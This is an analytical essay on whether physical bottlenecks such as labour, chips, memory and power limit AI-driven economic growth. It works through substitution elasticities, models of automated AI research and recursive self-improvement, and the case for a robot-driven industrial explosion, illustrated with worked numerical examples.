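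Suppose a is 0.5 and both X and Z start at 1, so output also starts at 1. AI then raises X tenfold while Z stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/Z). Output is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Raising X further only shrinks the first term towards zero, so output never exceeds 1 / 0.5 = 2. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of XZ, or about 3.2.

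| Elasticity | Output when X rises 10-fold | Output when X rises 1,000-fold | Ceiling | Share of spending on Z when X rises 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none | 24% |

When the elasticity is below 1, long-run growth falls towards the growth rate of the scarce input. Suppose X doubles every year, Z, the scarce input, grows 2% a year, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output grows 35% in the first year, 13% in the third, 5% in the fifth and 2.1% in the tenth. By then X is about a thousand times its starting level, but nearly all spending goes to Z. At an elasticity of 1, the same inputs would give growth of 43% every year. Above 1, growth would keep rising towards X's rate of 100% a year.

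So a short burst of very fast growth is possible even when physical work is a strict limit. The burst here is large because the work AI can do starts as half the economy. If it started at 5%, output could rise at most 5% above its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5.

### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues apply this formula to many tasks instead of two. Machines do some of the tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity between tasks is below 1. Machines' share of income then rises as they take over more tasks and falls as the goods they already make get cheaper.

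In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but growth stays steady and about two-thirds of income still goes to workers, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Explosive growth requires more than this:

- If machines do every task in producing goods, and technology keeps improving, the growth rate itself keeps rising.
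- If machines do every task in research, income can in theory become infinite in finite time, unless new ideas get harder to find too quickly.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, such an explosion can happen when machines do only about half of the tasks in each, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough.

If an AI became extremely capable at mental tasks alone, and physical tasks were essential, the direct effect on output would be modest. Such an AI might also find better ways to do physical work, but the laws of nature could still limit those improvements. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly because physics limits the share of heat an engine can turn into work. Economic growth did not speed up in that time.

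Charles Jones, one of the three, has since estimated with Tonetti how much automation contributed to American productivity between 1950 and 2023 (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). At automated tasks, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. But if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. Most of the gain came from using improving machines for more and more tasks.

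They then ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs and e is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. They estimate that all cognitive work is a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3 (they report 18%) and by 50% at 0.5.

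Their simulations include automated research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth reaches 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.

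The slow result rests on weak data about past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' estimated advantage across American business could have been as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. Their paper is also a draft, so its numbers may change.

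The simulations also start from the past, and many AI researchers object to this. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones gave 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30% because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The two views are consistent if this happens soon, which for physical work would be a sharp break from the record so far.

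### What if computers can do all essential work?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do any valuable work given enough compute. Restrepo, who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, also grows or becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, can stay the same size without holding back the rest of the economy.

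Restrepo finds that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. Once computers can do all of it, output grows at the same rate as compute. Wages settle at the cost of the compute needed to replace a worker, and workers' share of income falls towards zero, although their total pay is higher than before AGI.

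These results assume that every kind of work needs only a finite amount of compute and that compute grows without limit. Restrepo includes physical work by letting computers control machines and, where necessary, by treating "compute" as a bundle of computing power and energy. This rules out scarcity of physical inputs from the start. The results are therefore useful for describing where the economy would end up, but not for estimating how long it would take to get there if power, factories or robots are short.

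In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that for Restrepo's result to hold, AI would have to replace scarce materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that AI could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Their warning that compute growth may slow relies partly on older data, in which the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips, however, improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

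Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the premise about physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often very hard for machines, while some that people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, are easier. Bara assumes that physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones and considers two cases:

- **Compute stops growing.** People keep doing an essential physical task if automating it would take more compute than the world will ever have. The compute needed can be finite, as long as it is large enough.
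- **Compute grows without limit.** Any finite requirement is eventually met, so people keep a share of the work only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

In the second case, with an elasticity of 1, workers keep a constant share of income. If physical work accounts for half of output, output grows at the average of the growth rates of compute and physical work. A scarce input therefore slows growth permanently but doesn't cap it. With an elasticity below 1, growth would fall to the growth rate of physical work, so Bara's choice of 1 is fairly optimistic.

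In Bara's numerical example, computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92, but those dates aren't forecasts. The example assumes 10^22 operations of AI compute a year worldwide, but the figure elsewhere in the paper is 10^22 per second, about 30 million times more. The example also includes the labour of only about 500,000 full-time workers. And it assumes that compute grows 22% a year, while sales of AI computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At the faster rate, the 100-million-fold increase that takes 92 years in the example would take about 20.

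### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, as Jones and Tonetti report. When AI's effect is small, the gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over, measured by cost, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks, so the estimate doesn't depend on a ceiling like the one in the formula. If AI takes over 5% of tasks and cuts their cost by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years.

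Jones and Tonetti also report a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year. That gain would require something like a 25% saving on 28% of tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes low estimates for automation to the limited share of tasks that firms can automate profitably, and notes that the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI.

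The 2024 estimate was based on the models of that time. AI answers have since become much cheaper and AI agents can do much longer tasks, so the estimated share of tasks affected by AI is probably too low for the rest of the decade. It may still be reasonable for factories and building sites, where AI has changed little so far.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% a year. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century.

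Erdil and Besiroglu mainly argue that AI could make labour something people can invest in. Today an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can do nearly all work, extra output can be invested in more AI workers, which produce more output and more research, so Z in the formula is no longer fixed. Growth then speeds up as long as doubling all the inputs that investment can expand multiplies output by at least 1.6, because better technology supplies the rest. If land or energy can't expand, doubling the other inputs raises output by less, but they think the world could use perhaps 100 times as much land for building and 1,000 times as much energy.

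A second argument doesn't need better technology. They estimate that enough hardware and electricity to match one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Output would then grow more than 30% a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its income, which rich countries have often done. The necessary investment rate is:

lowest investment rate = (cost per AI worker / $150,000)^0.7

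The $15,000 per AI worker doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this and mention that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the cost would be $115,000 per worker and the economy would have to invest 83% of its income. If each robot did the work of three people by running all day, that share would be about 45%. Cheaper robots would lower it further, but the argument is much stronger for office work than for physical work.

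They also consider partial automation. Suppose AI does all but a fraction f of tasks almost for free. Then:

output after / output before = (1 / f)^(1 / (1 − e))

If AI automates all but a tenth of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation but only 10-fold under Jones and Tonetti's formula. The first figure is higher because Erdil and Besiroglu let all the workers and equipment that AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti keep the amount of work on those tasks fixed.

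| Work AI does almost for free | Elasticity | Output if replaced workers don't move | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a third | 0.3 | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| a third | 0.5 | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| nine-tenths | 0.3 | 2.7× | 27× |
| nine-tenths | 0.5 | 10× | 100× |

The truth is probably between the two columns. An accountant can learn to install cooling pipes, but electricians take years to train, and extra workers need tools and materials, so moving workers would help more over a decade than over two years.

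Even the larger gains would count as explosive growth only if they came quickly. At 30% a year, output takes about 12 years to rise 27-fold and 18 years to rise 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a long delay in automating physical tasks one of the better arguments against explosive growth. But they think the gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation would be 30 to 40 years at most.

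Although the two sides' headline numbers differ, both calculate that growth speeds up most near the end, when machines take over the last essential tasks.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines the parts of this debate in one simulation, in which investment buys compute, compute improves AI, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. It also includes adjustment costs, which make expanding quickly more expensive than expanding slowly, as buyers of transformers and memory have found. Its forecasts are only as reliable as the assumptions users choose, so it is more useful for testing how much a single assumption, such as the cost of building quickly, changes the result.

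*Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. As in the other models, the result depends on how fast AI spreads to the hardest tasks.

### What is the elasticity?

Most direct estimates measure how easily capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues with a mean estimate of 0.3, and individual studies that found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from another review. Nearly all of these are below 1, which favors the view that scarce inputs hold back growth.

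None of them measures how easily AI's work can replace physical work. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap. This is a good reason to expect the elasticity between tasks to be below 1, but it doesn't establish that it is 0.3. The exact value matters because Erdil and Besiroglu think an elasticity below about 0.33 would block very large gains but is probably too low to be realistic.

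Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers and other information technology. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. They say this is what an elasticity below 1 would produce.

However, the fall is rather small for such a huge increase. If computing grew 1,000-fold relative to everything else over those 25 years, a drop from 4.3% to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.95 in the two-input formula. The elasticity could be much lower only if people also kept finding new uses for computers, which held the share up. People did find new uses, but nobody knows how much they raised the share, so we can't tell from the share alone whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.9.

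Recent AI spending is ambiguous in the same way. Revenue at companies such as Anthropic rose steeply while the price of a given answer fell, which looks like an elasticity above 1. But new models also let customers use AI for work it couldn't do before. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating new ones can outweigh cost disease and raise capital's share of income. AI revenue can therefore rise now even if scarce inputs strictly limit growth later, once few tasks are left to automate.

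The elasticity of substitution seems most likely to be somewhat below 1 over a few years, since a data centre can't replace a transformer with more software. Over decades it is probably higher, because people can redesign products and buildings to need less of whatever is scarce.

### How the limit would show up in prices

If physical work were holding back the economy, its share of total spending would rise. In the example where X rises tenfold, that share rises from 50% to 91% at an elasticity of 0.5, stays at 50% at an elasticity of 1, and falls to 24% at an elasticity of 2.

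Higher wages for electricians wouldn't be enough to tell the three cases apart, because the price of physical work rises in all of them, by 3.3, 3.2 and 2.1 times. Each hour of it becomes more valuable when there is more of everything else. The share of spending that goes to physical work does distinguish the cases, because it also reflects how far buyers manage to do without it.

It will take a long time to get a clear answer from the share of economy-wide spending that goes to physical work. While AI does only a small part of all work, even a huge increase in its output barely changes that share. If AI's kind of work started at 5% of spending and its output rose tenfold, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the physical share would rise only from 95% to 99.5%. Meanwhile, the spread of AI to new tasks would lower the physical share, and statistics don't divide spending neatly into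 the two kinds of work.

Signs that a scarce input is limiting growth can appear sooner in single industries. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 buyers were spending several times as much on DRAM as a year earlier for barely more of it. Both changes are consistent with memory being hard to replace. They aren't yet evidence of a lasting limit, because memory makers are building factories and prices could fall in 2028. If the limit were lasting, memory, power equipment or skilled construction work would keep taking a larger share of spending for years after the new factories opened.

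## Could AI remove its own physical limits?

AI companies can get around a shortage of chips and power by using better software to get more out of the hardware they have, and this already makes up for a lot of missing hardware. They could also end the shortage if AI helped to build factories, chips and power plants much faster, but that is still mostly a prediction.

### More capability from the same chips

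Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. If it triples in a year, a company can reproduce last year's model with a third of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of its growth. One is a factor of 3 per year for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Two others, which cover all of model development, are factors of 3.5 and 10 per year.

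Effective compute is hardware compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the hardware compute behind a model grew 2.5 times a year, as recent chip sales have, and efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year. If hardware growth then slowed to 1.8 times a year, efficiency would have to grow 4.2 times a year to keep effective compute growing as fast. That rate is well within the range of the estimates of efficiency growth, so software could plausibly offset a hardware slowdown of the size that seems likely by 2030.

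Software has mattered more than hardware lately, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

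For a leading lab, 10^26 operations is a small amount of compute. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At an average of 40% of that rate, 100,000 H100s would finish 10^26 operations in about a month. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would need two and a half days.

OpenAI's data show a similar pattern for 2023 to 2025. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Those stages also use compute, so the progress wasn't purely algorithmic. The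 comparison is also rough because the models split up text differently. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so Epoch AI uses data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in capability came from more compute, and attributes the rest to better software. That remainder also includes gains from better training data. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, as Kaplan writes, they have also underestimated the contribution of software.

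### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

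The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others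 go faster.

As a rough calculation, if training compute had been growing 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, their combined growth was 13.5 times a year. Doubling the pace of progress would mean squaring that figure, to about 180. With compute still growing 4.5 times a year, efficiency would have to grow 40 times instead of 3. Some of the speed-up is therefore probably specific to the skills that benchmarks measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

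Even a 1.3-fold speed-up would be significant for hardware limits, since it came without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's supply of compute was growing very fast throughout, so the speed-up doesn't show that software progress can continue if that supply stops growing.

### Research needs compute too

AI researchers use most of their compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of the models it released. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven recent gains. If every new idea needs a large experiment to test it, a million automated researchers would mostly wait for the same chips.

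Whether they would depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which is the elasticity of substitution again, this time between research labour and research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the labs' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries, and got two very different answers:

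- When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6. In the two-input formula with equal weights, ten times as many researchers on the same chips would then do about 4.6 times as much effective research.
- When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero. Ten times as many researchers would then add nothing.

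The second model accounts for the continued growth of the largest AI models. If a lab's compute triples but its best model also takes three times as much compute to train, the lab can run no more full-scale tests than before.

Four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between these answers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer then depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues that found faster algorithmic progress at large scale (2.5 times a year) than at small scale (1.5 times), so some improvements help only with a lot of compute. In an extreme case, capability would equal compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 with the same chips would leave it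 at 100.

Labs may have found improvements that work at large scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects ten times as many chips next year has little reason to search for methods that work best on the chips it already has. If chips became the binding limit, researchers would look for different improvements. Efficiency gains also allow more experiments, since a method that halves the cost of training lets a lab run twice as many tests at the same level of capability on the same budget.

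Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are more pessimistic. They derive that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, must grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth fell from 4.5 times a year to 2 times, task length would grow less than half as fast. However, their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. It also does not fit well with METR's finding that progress sped up while growth in training compute did not.

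METR saw no sign that compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data, and it isn't confident in the result. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought that, at the margin, extra AI labour was worth more than extra experiments. That fits an elasticity well above zero, though the agents' share may have started so small that its growth took little compute from experiments.

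### When would the loop sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. This is often called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

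They estimate the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The second therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

The evidence so far suggests a smaller gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and the staff's estimate is probably too high.

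Faster algorithmic progress could push the loop past the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. But AI agents have since become a large new research input, so inputs have probably more than tripled each year, which raises the threshold again.

Staff estimates have also risen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees in October put their gain from the best internal model at about 12-fold. A 12-fold gain over the same 16 points would almost exactly match the threshold, but the internal model scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Also, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment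 to finish.

The loop could also run for a while and then stall. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that part cuts total compute to 55%, and no further improvement in it can cut the total below 50%. AI currently helps most where checking the result is easy, such as making code run faster. It may need new abilities before it can speed up the rest.

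More capable AI could also raise revenue, which would buy more chips. In principle this loop gets around the compute limit, and it has clearly helped Anthropic and OpenAI. But it works only if factories can raise output. Memory makers couldn't raise it enough in 2026, so most of the growth in DRAM spending came from higher prices.

### The industrial explosion argument

To raise the limit on hardware itself, AI would have to speed up physical production. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that it would do so dramatically. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

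1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast, because training compute, efficiency and the number of chips running models are all rising.
2. While AI's contribution is small, this hardly matters. Once it is about as large as the human contribution, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.
3. A century's worth of technological progress could then take less than a decade, and the new technology would include much better robots.
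4. Robots that can do nearly all physical work would end the economy's dependence on the number of workers.
5. Robots and factories would make more robots and factories, and output would grow as fast as that cycle could turn.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages of physical expansion. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could multiply physical output about tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the whole system of factories and robots could copy itself about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. In the last stage, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer this from past cost declines and from living things that already copy themselves that fast, and this stage has no bearing on the next few years.

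The tenfold gain from workers directed by AI looks too high. If AI took over most office work and all the displaced workers moved into physical work, the physical workforce might double. A tenfold gain in output would then require each worker to become five times as productive, in industries such as construction where output per worker has barely improved in fifty years. American plants that adopted AI also tended to lose productivity at first. Good instructions would help an inexperienced electrician a lot, but the electrician would still need cable and tools, and might have to wait for a transformer. Output doubling or tripling over several years seems more plausible.

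### The growth sum

The robot stage rests on a short sum. Let s be the share of output that the economy reinvests, v the value of capital (machines, buildings, mines and power plants) that it needs for one unit of yearly output, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. If labour is never scarce, output grows in step with capital, and the growth rate is:

g = s / v − d

If an economy reinvests a share s of its output each year and needs v units of capital per unit of annual output, its capital grows by s / v a year, minus the share that wears out. With s at 25%, v at 3 and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the economy grows by about 3% a year, roughly like the world today. The table changes one input at a time and keeps wear at 5%.

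| Case | s | v | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's economy | 0.25 | 3 | 3% | 21 years |
| Higher saving only | 0.5 | 3 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Less capital per unit of output only | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 45% | 1.9 years |

Copying the whole system once a year, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, would require even more. The economy would have to reinvest all its output, and its capital stock would have to be worth slightly less than one year's output.

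The 45% case requires, among other things, that robots do practically all the work, including mining, construction and repairing other robots, because any jobs left to people would limit the pace. Robots don't yet do practically all the work even in well-organised factories.

Capital would have to be about three times as productive as it is today. That is somewhat plausible, because much of today's capital is housing, which a robot economy wouldn't need, and many machines stand idle at night. Running equipment for three times as many hours would by itself cut v from 3 to 1, but it would also wear the equipment out faster. If wear tripled to 15%, growth would drop to 35% and the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years.

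Owners would also have to reinvest half of all output. China has come close to that share, but few other large economies have.

Data centres show how far present technology is from this. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the one-gigawatt site described earlier would need about 2.9 years of revenue to match its upfront cost, so v is about 2.9. About 15% of its capital wears out each year, so reinvesting half of the revenue would give growth of only about 2% a year, even before running costs. AI compute has grown so fast because outside investors added money and each new chip does more, and this calculation includes neither.

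### What could slow it down

The calculation assumes a lead time of one year between investment and working equipment. If the lead time were four years, as it often is for a leading-edge chip factory, the 45% case would grow by only about 22% a year and double in about three and a half years. Supporters reply that lead times are long partly because skilled workers and factory slots for equipment are scarce, and that abundant robots would relieve both shortages. This is a fair argument for transformers, where buyers are mostly waiting in a queue. It is weaker for chip factories, whose machines come from long chains of specialised suppliers that would all have to expand together.

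**Raw materials.** New mines often take more than a decade to open, but a small robot industry could at first get enough copper or steel by outbidding other buyers. An industry that used 1% of the world's copper and doubled its use every 1.9 years would need all of it after about twelve years. It would then have to find substitutes or open new mines, presumably using robots. Materials would therefore limit how far an industrial explosion could go more than whether it could start.

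**Permits.** Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People who doubt that permits will limit growth usually argue that a robot economy needs only one willing host, and that governments afraid of falling behind a rival will approve more than they do now. A desert site in a country that wants the investment could well get approval quickly, but the chip supply chain runs through a handful of places, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and can't easily move to the most permissive country.

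More AI thinking doesn't make a machine wear out faster in a durability test, and a new chip still takes months to manufacture before anyone can test it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments to speed up much less. Parallel tests and simulation help when a design resembles familiar ones, but they help least with the new kinds of robots and factories that step 3 of their argument depends on.

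**Human consent.** People would have to accept a very different economy, and they might refuse. If the reinvested share of output rose from 25% to 50%, consumption would at first fall by a third. At 45% annual growth, it would recover in just over a year, so the sacrifice could be short if the growth arrives on time and its owners share it. Workers who expected to lose their jobs and bargaining power would have good reasons to vote against the change, even if average consumption rose. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that institutions run on fixed schedules, which technology doesn't shorten.

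Even if all these objections failed, a robot economy would start small. If it began at 1% of world output and grew 45% a year while everything else grew 3%, it would take more than thirteen years to match the rest. Converting existing car and electronics factories would give it a larger start. But if growth at that rate began in 2028, the robot economy would only have tripled by the end of 2030, too late to change the outlook for chips and power this decade.

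### What people expected in November 2026

Experts were divided well before the latest results. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025, describes how some observers saw AI's role in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In METR's August 2025 forecasting study, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%.

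Many people shortened their AI timelines during 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

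AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for that change. Mathematics is the most favourable case for the software route, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Progress there is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI can improve research that has to wait for experiments, and almost no evidence of how quickly it can speed up the wiring of a data centre.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 case for explosive growth, expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November that Dwarkesh Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Someone can therefore think explosive growth is quite likely this century and still expect physical limits to last through the 2030s.

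In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and its results on open-ended ones.

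Evidence from factories and building sites fits their view better than Dwarkesh Patel's, but evidence from AI labs fits his better. If both sides are right about the area they know best, AI researchers could automate much of their own work before 2030 and still depend on chips from factories that took four years to build.
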